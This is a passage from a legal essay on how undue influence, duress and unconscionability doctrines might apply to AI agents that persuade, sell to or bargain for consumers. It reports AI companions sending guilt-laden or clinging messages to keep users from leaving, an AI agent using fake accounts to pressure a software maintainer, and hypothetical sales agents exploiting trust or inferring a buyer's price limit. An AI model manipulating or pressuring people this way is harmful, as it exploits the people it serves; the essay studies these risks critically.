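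The Californian rule works better against high pressure than against great skill. The seven signs describe how people bully one another, and an AI agent could avoid nearly all of them. It could make its offer at midday, tell the customer to take a week and suggest that she call a lawyer, and still be more persuasive than any salesperson she had met. It might also convince her judgement, perhaps by giving her a large number of facts, which worked well in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The court itself said that a woman who buys a dress on impulse cannot return it because the saleswoman used all her wiles. However, it also said that an ordinary person facing "extraordinary force" is as badly matched as a weak person facing ordinary force, and a lawyer could use that sentence to build an argument about the capability gap.

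### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some AI products already use pressure of a kind the Californian judges would recognise. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied six apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. A language model played the user, chatted for four rounds and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps replied with an emotionally manipulative message 37.4% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that leaving would hurt the companion. A few described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, sent no manipulative messages, so a company can evidently build a companion without them.

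The researchers then tested the messages on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. When the companion replied with a plain goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds, compared with 3.6 messages and 98 seconds when it said it wanted to tell them one more thing. Curiosity, not enjoyment, explained much of the effect of that reply, while the needier or more controlling messages worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

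This is good evidence of pressure, but it reveals little about trust. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In the first experiment, guilt, which one might expect between friends, explained none of the effects. The tactics resemble what the officials did at Odorizzi's door more than the influence that Miss Allcard obeyed. Staying in a chat for another minute and a half is also very different from signing a contract. But a sales agent could respond in the same way when a customer says she would like to think about it overnight.

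### Evidence of trust and attachment

Evidence that people depend on AI comes mostly from surveys. About half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026), and many users say they turn to them for emotional or mental health support. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* reports that about a third of American teenagers see chatbots as a source of friendship or emotional support, and that 12% tell them things they would not tell family or friends. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report for the European consumer organisation BEUC, tested three companions and attributes the relationship-like way people use them to features such as memory, constant availability and the mirroring of users' emotions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that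 a companion able to adjust to a user's personality and tastes may have more influence over what the user does.

These findings make it plausible that some users trust an AI enough to satisfy the first step of the English test, but they don't show how many would make a large transaction on its advice. Several of the figures concern teenagers, who can already cancel most contracts because of their age. A court would look at one claimant and one assistant, so a message such as "You decide, you know my accounts better than I do" would be much better evidence than a survey.

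An AI companion raises an extra problem at the second step, because affection is an ordinary motive for a gift. That is why the law does not presume influence between spouses. Suppose a lonely man pays $50,000 for digital presents for his AI companion. Love seems a poor explanation for the company's gain, though the company could offer it as one. The companion has no use for the money, which goes to the company that designed the companion to win his affection. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) proposes prohibiting undisclosed promotional content in emotional conversations with an AI, which would address one version of this problem in advance.

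### Why covert manipulation may fall outside the doctrine

English courts have developed undue influence through disputes between people, and Paterson and Bant (2026) note in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that the doctrine generally applies between people. Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, argues that it does not cover the most advanced covert manipulation by AI. Faraoni imagines a tired father who distrusts medicine. A company that sells sleeping pills learns from his data that he buys things when he is worried about his baby. It fills his screen with true stories about accidents caused by exhausted parents, then shows him an advertisement in his father's favourite colour before a long drive. The man buys the pills without noticing that an AI has influenced him.

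Faraoni gives three reasons why undue influence would not help this man. First, he has no relationship with a system he does not know is there. Second, the relationships in the decided cases are between humans, and the AI gets its influence from data rather than his trust. Third, buying a packet of pills at a fair price does not call for explanation.

Ms A's case differs on nearly every point. She knew she was talking with an AI agent, it learned about her finances because she trusted it with her bills, and her transaction is large. The remaining obstacle is that her relationship was not with a human. This obstacle seems fairly weak, since the House of Lords refused to limit the types of relationship that count, and in *Bundy* a bank lost a mortgage because of the trust a customer placed in it. But that bank acted through human staff, and no English court has yet decided whether trust in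 a company's software is enough.

### Whose influence, and does anyone have to do wrong?

An AI agent has no legal personality, so Ms A cannot sue it. She does not need to, because the remedy is against whoever received the property. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Bowen described the rule as a restraint on the recipient's conscience. Here the recipient is the finance firm, which also chose the agent's purpose.

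The firm might answer that it never meant to exploit anyone. Perhaps it told the agent to be helpful and to sell home finance, and the agent found by itself that three weeks of help made a sale more likely. *Allcard* suggests that this defence would fail. The judges said that courts step in as a matter of public policy, to prevent the abuse of influential relationships, whether or not the recipient has done wrong. According to Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, the Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2004, when it ruled against a woman who was defending a gift and stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing.

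But the judges in *Etridge* wrote of abuse and betrayal, which sound like wrongs, and scholars disagree about the basis of the doctrine. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued in 1995 that it protects people whose dependence on someone else has impaired their judgement to an exceptional degree. Rick Bigwood replied in 1996 that its basis is the stronger party's exploitation of the weaker one. An AI agent may have no intentions, and its owner may have had good ones, which would make no difference on Birks and Chin's view, but Bigwood's would still require a court to find exploitation.

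Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts could find intent in an AI system that behaves as if it had a purpose. Legal intent, they argue, has never been simply a matter of what goes on in someone's mind, and courts routinely infer it from conduct or attribute one party's intent to another. If an agent keeps raising home finance with the customers who check its advice least, a court could treat the firm as exploiting them.

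Even without such a finding, there is a good reason not to require much blame, because cancelling the deal would only put both sides back where they started. Ms A would return the $40,000 and the firm would give up its share of the house. An innocent firm would lose its profit from a bargain it should not have had, which is much milder than a fine.

Undue influence is harder to invoke when a person trusts one company's assistant but buys from another company. In *Etridge*, likewise, the husbands had the influence but the banks got the mortgages, and a wife could resist the bank only if it was on notice of her husband's conduct. By analogy, a customer whose personal assistant steered her to an unconnected lender could cancel the loan only if the lender had reason to suspect a problem. The lender might have such a reason if it paid the assistant's maker a commission. Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries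 and the Law*, would instead hold the company that deploys the assistant responsible for the trust it cultivates, regardless of its terms of service.

### Ms A after three weeks

Suppose Ms A asks an English court to cancel her deal. Courts presume influence in some relationships, but a person's relationship with an AI agent is not one of them, so she has to prove that she trusted it. Her evidence is that it helped with her household finances for three weeks, which is close to the *Etridge* example of trusting someone to manage one's money. The firm could reply that helping with bills is clerical work, like a bank's, and that three weeks is short. (Osborn had known Pritler for well over a year.) The court would probably decide the point from the chat record. Ms A has a good case if she regularly asked the agent what to do and then did it, but not if she checked its suggestions with her daughter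 and rejected half of them.

She must then show that the deal calls for explanation. She gave up a share worth $120,000 at today's prices for $40,000. The firm would say that she pays nothing until the house sells, and that it may have to wait twenty years for its money. That delay explains some of the difference, and many older homeowners have sensible reasons to want cash now. A court would want to know what other firms pay. If a competitor would have given her $70,000 for the same share, it is hard to think of an ordinary motive for taking $40,000, apart from her trust in the agent.

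If she gets this far, the firm has to show that she decided freely. It could use the chat record to prove that the agent explained every figure, which is more than Osborn did for Pritler. But the explanation came from the agent whose influence is in question, and she could have understood the figures and still been under that influence. Nobody outside the firm advised her, and she accepted in the chat. On these facts she would have a good chance of winning, although no court has applied the doctrine to an AI agent. She would need to act fairly soon after realising what had happened, or she could lose as Miss Allcard did.

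### The same offer after ten minutes

Now suppose that Ms A first met the agent ten minutes before it made the offer. The price is the same and she still has no adviser. She has had little time to develop trust in the agent, so the burden of proof would probably not shift, and she would have to prove that it put improper pressure on her. She might succeed if it told her that the offer would expire at midnight and that she had no time to call her daughter. If it simply argued very well, the doctrine of undue influence would barely help her.

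This distinction makes some sense, because people expect a stranger to be selling something and lower their guard with someone who has been looking after them. But it assumes that strangers are hard to persuade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was very persuasive after about 14 minutes with people it had never met, and in De Freitas and colleagues' work, a longer conversation made no difference. So in the version where the law protects Ms A less, the deal could be just as bad for her and the persuasion just as effective.

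Her lawyer could argue that a large capability gap is itself a form of ascendancy, which can satisfy the first step in place of trust. This has some support, since the House of Lords said that no single word captures every case and mentioned domination and control alongside trust. However, the judges had in mind ascendancy that one person has acquired over another, and an agent can be extremely capable without having acquired ascendancy over a woman it has just met. If ability alone were enough, every customer of such an agent would pass the first step, as would many clients of a brilliant human negotiator.

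### Would ordinary purchases become unsafe?

Even a rule that requires real trust could cover a huge number of transactions. If millions of people rely on an assistant to choose their groceries, insurance and holidays, sellers may fear that customers will come back months later and say they were under its influence.

The House of Lords dealt with a similar worry about human relationships. Lord Nicholls said it would be absurd to presume undue influence whenever a child gives a parent a Christmas present or a client agrees to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. So the transaction must also call for explanation. The worse the deal is for the weaker party, the more convincing the explanation has to be. Buying an $80 coffee machine at the usual price needs no explanation, however much the buyer trusts the assistant that recommended it.

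That protects most everyday shopping, but it leaves small exploitative deals untouched, as Faraoni complains. An assistant might sign its user up for a dozen unnecessary subscriptions at $15 a month each. None would look odd alone, but together they would cost her over $2,000 a year. A court might treat them as one transaction. In *Hammond* the judges treated four cheques over about two weeks as one gift, but combining separate purchases would go further.

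Sellers would face more uncertainty over pensions, loans and home improvements, where prices vary and a poor deal can look like a personal preference. Some might stop their assistants from giving advice, which would also hurt customers. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot helped many investors when it recommended the better fund. But a firm that offers a fair price has little to explain, so most of the risk would fall on firms that sell bad deals to people who trust them.

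The second step would be hardest to apply to a contract like the 4,000-clause mortgage, because the homeowner has to show that the deal calls for explanation, yet no human can tell her whether it is a bad one. A court could reasonably hold that a contract calls for explanation when only the seller's AI agent can explain it. This would extend the existing rule, because judges have so far applied the phrase to transactions that look suspicious to an ordinary observer, and this one might just look complicated.

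## Bargaining power: duress, necessity and unconscionable bargains

If Ms A had met the AI agent only ten minutes before its offer, she could hardly say that it had abused her trust. Two other grounds for escaping a contract, duress and unconscionability, do not depend on trust. Duress applies when one side uses illegitimate pressure to obtain the agreement of someone who has no reasonable alternative. Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce an unfair bargain made by a party who could not protect their own interests. Courts have kept duress narrow, and they disagree about how far unconscionability should reach.

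### Hard bargaining is not duress

Times Travel, a small family firm in Birmingham, made nearly all its money selling tickets for Pakistan International Airlines, then the only airline that flew direct between the UK and Pakistan. The firm believed the airline owed it commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice to end their contract and cut the firm's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put it out of business. One of the firm's directors asked to take a draft of a new contract away to read and show to a lawyer, but the airline refused. A week after the cut, the firm signed the new contract, in which it gave up its claims for past commission.

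To prove economic duress in English law, a claimant must show that the other side applied illegitimate pressure, that this caused them to agree, and that they had no reasonable alternative. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the airline disputed only whether its pressure was illegitimate, and the judges decided unanimously that it was not. The airline had a legal right to end the contract and to reduce the number of tickets it supplied, and Lord Hodge described its conduct as "hard-nosed commercial negotiation" by a monopoly supplier. Times Travel lost even though the trial judge had found that the airline owed it the largest of the sums in dispute.

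English law has no general rule against using superior bargaining power. Lord Denning proposed one in *Bundy*, the case of the farmer who mortgaged his home for his son's company, but the House of Lords rejected it ten years later. The judges in *Times Travel* repeated that controlling monopolies is a job for Parliament.

Lawful pressure can amount to duress in rare cases. Lord Hodge identified two kinds. In one, someone uses knowledge of a crime to get a benefit, as when a bank hinted in the 1860s that it would prosecute a man's son for forgery unless the father took on the debt. In the other, someone who has wronged the claimant uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre them into such a weak position that they have to drop their claim. For example, some shipowners promised a customer a vessel to carry scrap metal to China, but hired it out to somebody else. They assured the customer that they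 would find a replacement and pay for any losses. Once it was too late for the customer to look elsewhere, they offered a replacement only if it gave up its claims.

An AI agent could therefore bargain very hard without committing duress. The UK Supreme Court discussed a New Zealand case in which three men had an offer of A$112 million for their company. One of them owned 6.2% of it and refused to sell unless each of the others paid him an extra A$2 million. They paid, and the New Zealand court later let him keep the money. An AI agent that worked out exactly how badly the other parties wanted a sale could do the same.

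If a firm's AI agent used deception to pressure someone into a contract, a court could call the pressure illegitimate much more easily than if the agent had simply refused to improve its offer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

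### When someone needs the deal at any price

Sometimes the pressure comes from the situation and not from the other party. In a 1903 English case, the captain of a ship in danger asked a tug for help, and the tug's captain demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The court cut his reward to £200, although the decision may have depended on special rules for rescue at sea.

English courts can set aside an unconscionable bargain only under strict conditions. The weaker party must have been at a serious disadvantage, for example through poverty, ignorance or lack of advice. The stronger party must have exploited this in a morally culpable way, and the terms must be oppressive, not merely hard. Most successful claimants have been individuals with a personal weakness, such as confusion in old age or emotional strain.

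Suppose a storm strands a man and his sick child at an airport at midnight, when every hotel nearby is full. An apartment rental company's AI agent infers from his messages that he will pay almost anything and charges him $600 for a night that usually costs $150. He would struggle to show duress, because the company did not cause the storm and is generally free to turn him away. In England he would also find it hard to show moral culpability if no human at the company knew about his situation, but his claim would have a better chance in Canada.

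### Uber's $14,500 fee

David Heller delivered food in Toronto through the UberEats app. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary of his case, he earned between C$400 and C$600 a week before taxes and expenses. To get the work, he clicked to accept a long standard contract that required every dispute to go to mediation and then arbitration in the Netherlands. The contract did not mention that starting this process would cost US$14,500, which was close to his annual income. He said a typical driver's claim against Uber was for less than $100.

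Heller sued in Ontario in 2017, arguing that drivers were employees, and Uber asked the courts to halt the case because he had agreed to arbitration. In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), eight of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held the arbitration clause invalid. Seven of the eight found it unconscionable and set out two elements that a claimant has to prove.

The first is inequality of bargaining power, which exists when one party cannot adequately protect their interests in the process of making the contract. The disadvantage does not have to be so serious that the person lacks capacity. The judges gave two common examples:

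- **Necessity.** The weaker party depends so heavily on the deal that they would accept almost any terms.
- **Cognitive asymmetry.** Only one party could, as a practical matter, understand and appreciate the full import of the terms. This may be because of a personal vulnerability or because the terms are dense and difficult.

The second element is an improvident bargain, one that unduly advantages the stronger party or unduly disadvantages the weaker one. Courts judge this at the time the contract was made, so a deal that turns out badly because of later events does not qualify. The test depends on the type of inequality. Almost any deal leaves a desperate person better off, so courts would ask whether it unduly enriched the stronger party, for instance through a price far above the market rate. The man at the airport could rely on this. If someone did not understand the terms, courts ask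 whether those terms defeat their reasonable expectations or unfairly surprise them.

The two elements are connected because people with equal bargaining power rarely agree to terrible terms. A clearly unfair bargain can therefore be evidence that one side could not protect itself.

Heller could not negotiate the contract, and Uber was far more sophisticated than he was. The judges added that even a driver who read the whole contract would have had no reason to suspect the fee, because the contract referred to a set of arbitration rules without including them. They did not say that every standard contract involves unequal bargaining power. Some standard contracts explain unusual terms clearly, and good advice can also help the weaker party.

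Cognitive asymmetry comes closer to the capability gap than anything in the doctrines discussed so far. It still would not cover every contract with a very capable AI agent, because what matters is whether the person can understand the terms. A woman buying a train ticket can. The homeowner with the 4,000-clause mortgage cannot, and neither can her lawyer. She might also benefit from the judges' view that a court can strike out one clause without cancelling the whole contract. If clause 2,713 suddenly doubled her payments, she could attack that clause and keep the house. But she would have to show that the clause was already unfair when she signed, and the only party able to work out its likely effects at that time may have been the lender's AI agent. (No court has applied *Heller* to a contract like this.)

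### Exploitation that nobody knew about

The judges rejected Uber's proposal for a stricter test, under which the stronger party must have knowingly taken advantage of the weaker one. Deliberate exploitation can be strong evidence of unequal bargaining power, but a claimant does not have to prove it, because a weaker party is "as disadvantaged by inadvertent exploitation as by deliberate exploitation". Requiring knowledge would also protect many standard contracts from challenge, since the firm and the customer may never have interacted.

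Australian law does require some knowledge. Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* sets out the leading case, decided by the High Court of Australia in 1983. Mr and Mrs Amadio, aged 76 and 71, had emigrated from Italy and had little formal education. Their son, a property developer, appeared rich, but his company could not pay its debts. He asked his parents to guarantee its overdraft and told them they would risk about $50,000 for six months. A bank manager, Mr Virgo, brought the documents to their house. He corrected Mr Amadio about the six months but explained nothing else. The guarantee had no limit, and the bank later demanded nearly $240,000.

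Most of the judges refused to enforce the guarantee. Justice Mason said it is unconscionable to take advantage of someone when you know that a special disadvantage prevents them from judging their own interests. He said it is also enough to know facts that would make any reasonable person suspect this. He attributed the manager's knowledge to the bank.

Suppose an AI agent had collected the signatures by video call, and the transcript showed Mr Amadio saying he was glad he couldn't lose more than $50,000, but nobody at the bank read it. If a court treated the agent's records as the bank's knowledge, the Amadios would win, with better evidence than they had in 1983. If the court looked for a human who knew, as in the Singapore bitcoin case, the bank might keep its guarantee.

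The risk for customers grew in 2013, when the High Court rejected a claim by a gambler who had lost about A$20 million at a Melbourne casino. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne*, it held that heedlessness of the other party's interests, or indifference to them, is not enough to make a bargain unconscionable. An AI agent that tries thousands of sales approaches and keeps whichever ones work may be indifferent in this way. Klenk thinks this kind of carelessness makes influence manipulative, but in Australia it might not undo the sale. But in *Stubbings v Jams 2* (2022), the same court ruled against lenders whose agent had deliberately avoided learning about a borrower's finances. A firm that designed its AI agent so that no employee would see signs of vulnerability could lose for the same reason.

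The Canadian rule avoids these difficulties because it is based on what happened to the weaker party. It also gives firms a reason to look for unfair bargains before a court finds them, whereas a rule based on what the firm knew gives it a reason not to inspect what its AI agent has learned about customers.

### The store that kept a claim on everything

American courts developed their own version in *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co* (D.C. Circuit, 1965). Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on instalments from a store in Washington. She was raising seven children on $218 a month from the government, and the store had written her income on the back of her last contract. By April 1962 she owed only $164. She then bought a stereo for about $514 and soon fell behind. The store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

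It could do this because an obscure clause spread each payment over all her purchases. After she bought the stereo, about $7.60 of every $10 she paid went towards it and the rest towards the older goods. Nothing became fully hers until she had paid for everything, so each new purchase put all the old ones at risk again.

The judges said that unconscionability generally involves an "absence of meaningful choice" together with terms that unreasonably favour the other side. They doubted that people with little bargaining power really consent to harsh terms when they sign them with little knowledge of what they say. They sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether these contracts met the test. They came close to treating meaningful consent as a condition of valid consent, but only when the terms are also unfair.

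### The case against a broad doctrine

Justice Brown agreed that Uber's clause was invalid, but thought his colleagues in *Heller* had given the wrong reason. "Almost every contract involves some difference in bargaining power," he wrote, and earlier cases had involved people with a particular vulnerability, such as captains stranded at sea. If an ordinary standard contract is enough, he argued, judges could review almost any consumer contract for fairness. He also defended the knowledge requirement, because a firm needs to be able to tell whether a contract will stand when it makes it, and should not lose its bargain over the other party's weakness if it knew nothing about it.

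Justice Brown would have struck out the clause because it blocked access to justice, which is against public policy. This approach has the advantage of not depending on what Heller understood. He pointed out that the majority's reasoning seems to allow Uber to cure the problem by stating the fee clearly. This objection matters more with AI, because a good agent could explain the $14,500 fee in ten languages and check that each driver understood it, and the drivers would still be unable to sue.

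Justice Côté, who dissented, would have sent Heller to arbitration if Uber advanced the fees. She thought the majority had set the threshold for inequality "so low as to be practically meaningless" for standard contracts. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* finds these criticisms compelling. It adds that the majority relied on American law without noticing how much it varies between states. Many US courts require something beyond difficult wording, such as economic compulsion or too little time to read.

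These are good reasons to worry about the first element on its own. The second element limits the doctrine much more, since an ordinary standard contract at a normal price is safe even if the customer understood very little of it. But "unduly" is vague, and a firm with an unusual product may not know whether its terms are acceptable until somebody sues.

The doctrine may also hurt the people it protects by making credit harder for them to get. In his dissent in *Walker-Thomas*, Judge Danaher noted that many people on public assistance need credit, and that stores that give it to them expect their prices to cover the risk. He thought Williams fully understood her position. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in 1975 that the store's clause could make sense for both sides. Used goods lose value quickly, so a stereo alone is poor security for its own price. A customer who can also offer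 her older goods as security may get credit that a store would otherwise refuse.

Interest-rate caps provide some evidence for this effect. J. Brandon Bolen and colleagues found that after Illinois limited rates to 36% in 2021, the number of loans to borrowers with poor credit fell by 44%. Some of those borrowers may have been better off without the loan. Unconscionability probably has a smaller effect than a cap, because courts strike down terms case by case. AI may also weaken the argument for harsh terms. A lender that can predict each borrower's risk accurately has less need to impose the same severe clause on every poor customer.

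### Was Ms A's bargain improvident?

Ms A received $40,000 in exchange for 30% of her house's eventual sale price. If the house's value grows by 3% a year and she sells after ten years, it will be worth $400,000 × 1.03¹⁰, or about $537,600, and the firm will receive about $161,300. That is just over four times what the firm paid, a return of 15% a year.

We can also work out what share would have been fair. If 8% a year is a reasonable return, $40,000 should grow to about $86,400 after ten years. That is about 16% of the house's value, not 30%. The result depends heavily on when she sells:

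| Sale after | House is worth | Firm receives | Firm's yearly return | Share that would return 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $463,700 | $139,100 | 28% | 13% |
| 10 years | $537,600 | $161,300 | 15% | 16% |
| 20 years | $722,400 | $216,700 | 9% | 26% |

At 8% a year, a 30% share is fair only if she stays for about 23 years, until she is 93. The firm could argue for a higher rate, because house prices may fall, she may neglect repairs and it cannot know how long it will wait. But even at 12%, its share after ten years should be about 23%.

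A court has to judge the bargain as it stood when she accepted, so it would need an estimate of how long she was likely to stay. One can infer from this rule that the firm would struggle to defend the price by pointing to the chance of twenty years if its own AI agent had predicted five. If the estimate was ten years or less, the bargain looks improvident.

She would still need to show inequality of bargaining power. She was not desperate and the terms were short, but the contract gave a percentage and a sum of money without the yearly cost, which she needed to compare the deal with a loan. If the agent could calculate that cost and she could not, she has a reasonable argument for cognitive asymmetry, and the poor price would support it. In Canada this argument would help her almost as much if she had known the agent for ten minutes as for three weeks, whereas a claim of undue influence would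 be much weaker after only ten minutes. In Australia she would also have to show that she had a special disadvantage and that the firm knew enough to suspect it. In England she would need to prove morally culpable exploitation, so she would probably do better with undue influence if she had the three weeks of chats as evidence.

### A price of $98

Suppose a woman wants a used bicycle and would pay at most $100 for it. The shop paid $60 for it, and similar bicycles usually sell for $75. At the usual price, she gains $25 and the shop gains $15. But the shop's AI agent works out her limit from the way she writes and sells her the bicycle for $98. She gains $2 and the shop gains $38.

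Neither side is worse off than if there had been no sale. The total gain is still $40, and she prefers the bicycle to her $98. If the agent didn't lie, it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with the deal.

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a transaction can benefit both people and still be exploitative if one of them takes an unfair share of the gain. His benchmark was the price in a competitive market, where no seller can take advantage of a particular buyer's needs or weaknesses. By that standard the fair price is about $75, and the shop has taken $23 too much.

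But the shop was free not to sell her a bicycle, which would have left her $2 worse off. It seems odd that a deal that helps her a little should be worse than no deal. Wertheimer took this puzzle seriously, and separated the question of whether exploitation is wrong from whether the law should prevent it. If courts refused to enforce the price of $98, this shop would probably sell at $75, since it would still make $15. But a shop whose costs were $90 would stop selling to her, and the rule would leave her without the bicycle.

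The price would probably not count as improvident under *Heller*. It is 31% above the usual price, she was not desperate, and price is the one term every buyer understands. Courts that have intervened because of price alone have usually done so over much larger gaps. In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp* (1969), a New York court ruled for a couple on welfare who had agreed to pay $900, before credit charges, for a freezer worth $300. Contract law tolerates a $23 overpayment, partly because buyers can usually shop elsewhere.

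That assumption might fail if every shop used an AI agent. Each would find the same signs in her messages and ask for about $98. The "usual price" would then be an average of the most that different buyers would pay, and a court would lose its main benchmark for judging whether a price is fair. No one would bother to challenge these sales individually, but a company that took an extra $23 from each of a million customers would make an extra $23 million.

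### Can AI agents find a buyer's limit?

So far, AI agents are better at working out what the other side wants than at using that knowledge to get a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bargained with one another over several features of a deal at once. Agents given information about the other side's preferences used it accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better results. They often made concessions without getting enough in return, and the final agreement depended heavily on the opening offers.

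*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found that when only one side knew all the facts, the other side captured more of the gain. This held for every model, whether the informed side was the buyer or the seller. Economic theory predicts the opposite. The informed agents may have done worse because they were too honest about what they knew.

An agent like that would probably not get $98 for the bicycle. But this is weak reassurance for consumers. The agents in these studies were bargaining with other AI agents, which may be harder or easier to exploit than people are. A firm could also let specialised software set the price and use the AI agent only to persuade the customer to accept it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people with different kinds of software in a trading game, each playing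 within its own group. People and GPT-4o achieved between 54% and 69% of the greatest possible total gain, while statistical programs written for the task achieved between 74% and 80%. (That measures how many good trades each group found, not who would win against whom.)

*LLM Rationalis?*, an earlier comparison from 2025, found that people adapted smoothly to their opponent's position, whereas four AI models stuck to extreme offers whatever their bargaining strength. Newer models in that study were no better. Given how much AI has improved at other tasks since then, this weakness may not last.

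Fewer researchers have had people bargain against AI. In 2023 Johannes Schneider and colleagues let more than 40 people haggle over a price with a language model. The results varied widely, and some participants did well by tricking the model. Software has done better in real negotiations. In a pilot that Remko Van Hoek and colleagues described in 2022, a Walmart chatbot reached agreement with 64% of 89 suppliers and saved the company about 1.5%. However, suppliers could refuse without serious loss, and the chatbot often gave them something they wanted in exchange.

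People may also behave differently when their opponent is a machine. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Alan Sanfey and colleagues found in 2003 that people were less likely to reject an unfair offer when a computer made it. If this holds for shopping, AI agents have an advantage even without superior negotiating skill, because customers are less likely to reject their unfair offers. But in 2024 Ali Ozkes and colleagues found that people generally treated algorithms and human opponents alike, though they were more willing to give up money when a human would receive the algorithm's earnings.

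Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, designed a more realistic version in which people exchange up to three rounds of offers in real time with a person or a GPT-based agent. In one condition, the agent's earnings may affect another participant. That condition is closer to a commercial deal, since a firm's AI agent always bargains on behalf of someone. Fu and colleagues note that little is known about how people respond to such an opponent when offers go back and forth. None of these experiments tests whether an AI agent can learn a real customer's limit and then hold out for nearly all of it, which is the question that matters most for the $98 price.

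### Personalised prices

A firm can charge people different amounts without haggling by predicting what each customer will pay and showing them that price. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that companies selling pricing tools could use details such as a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements.

The best evidence on who gains from personalised prices comes from an experiment that Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra published in 2023. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a website where businesses advertise jobs, and used randomly varied prices to train a model that predicted what each business would pay. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. Customers lost overall, but more than 60% paid less than they would have under the single price.

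For example, a student at the bicycle shop who will pay at most $70 won't buy a bicycle at the usual price of $75. If the AI agent offers it to him for $68, he gains $2 and the shop gains $8. But people who will pay more are not always richer. Someone may be willing to pay a lot because she is in a hurry, does not know the usual price or needs the product for her health. An AI agent that sets prices only by willingness to pay will charge her more in each case.

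Most law on the subject requires disclosure. Since 2022, EU rules have obliged online traders to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated decision-making. New York has required many businesses since November 2025 to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Discrimination law may forbid prices based on characteristics such as race, but in general a firm can charge whatever a customer agrees to. (Laws that control unfair terms often leave the main price alone as long as it is clear.)

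A notice of this kind may make a customer suspicious, but she can't tell from it whether she is in the position of the student or of the woman who paid $98. Showing her what other people recently paid for the same thing would be more useful. She would then know that $75 was normal and could refuse to pay more, and a court would still have a market price to compare the bargain with.

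## Letting one's own AI agent agree

If consent is in doubt because one side is far more capable, an obvious remedy is to give the other side a capable AI agent too. The woman who paid $98 for a $75 bicycle bargained alone against the shop's AI agent. An agent of her own might have checked the prices at forty other shops before it answered. An agent could also read the 4,000-clause mortgage for the homeowner who cannot follow it.

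Such agents already exist. In January 2025 OpenAI released a preview of Operator, an AI agent that could use websites to buy goods, book train tickets and reserve restaurant tables for its user. A more recent example, Meta's Muse, reached the UK in November 2026. In *A Requiem for the 'Illusion' of Consent in Consumer Contracts?*, Mouttotos (2025) reports that travel firms are developing agents that will hold customers' credit cards and make bookings, and other firms robot lawyers for consumers.

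### Agreeing once instead of every time

A man who tells his AI agent to renew his car insurance for less than $900 a year agrees in advance to accept whichever policy the agent picks within that limit. He has not agreed to a particular policy, because he hasn't seen one. He has given the agent general authority to act for him, and each later deal binds him because of that authority.

People have long given this kind of authority to other people. The broader the authority, the less it shows about what the person giving it wants. "Car insurance under $900" covers most of what the man cares about, but "look after my money" covers so little that an agent might take it to include selling part of his house. In England, someone who gives another person a lasting power of attorney over her finances needs an independent person to certify that she understands it and that nobody is pressuring her,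 whereas connecting a bank account to an AI agent may take only a few clicks.

Legal scholars disagree about whether a vague instruction to an AI agent is enough to bind its owner, and Gilbert + Tobin describe two positions. Lauren Scholz argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show a definite enough intention to support a contractual promise. Oliver holds that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an open offer on whatever terms the program negotiates. Oliver's approach is simpler for courts because nobody has to work out what the program intended, but a careless instruction could bind a person to almost anything. Scholz's approach protects the owner more but leaves more risk with the seller, who usually cannot see the instructions.

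### Who is bound when programs make the contract

US legislators addressed contracts made by software before AI agents existed. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The drafters reasoned that the intention to contract comes from programming and using the machine. One of their examples was a computer that reorders goods when stock runs low. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, point out that the federal E-SIGN Act also accepts such contracts, as long as the law attributes the electronic agent's action to the person it would bind.

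Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose a woman orders from a store's electronic agent and types 1,000 instead of 100. If the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel the order, but she must report the mistake promptly, return the goods or follow the store's reasonable instructions about them, and not have benefited from them. The store cannot take this right away in its terms, but it can avoid such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen.

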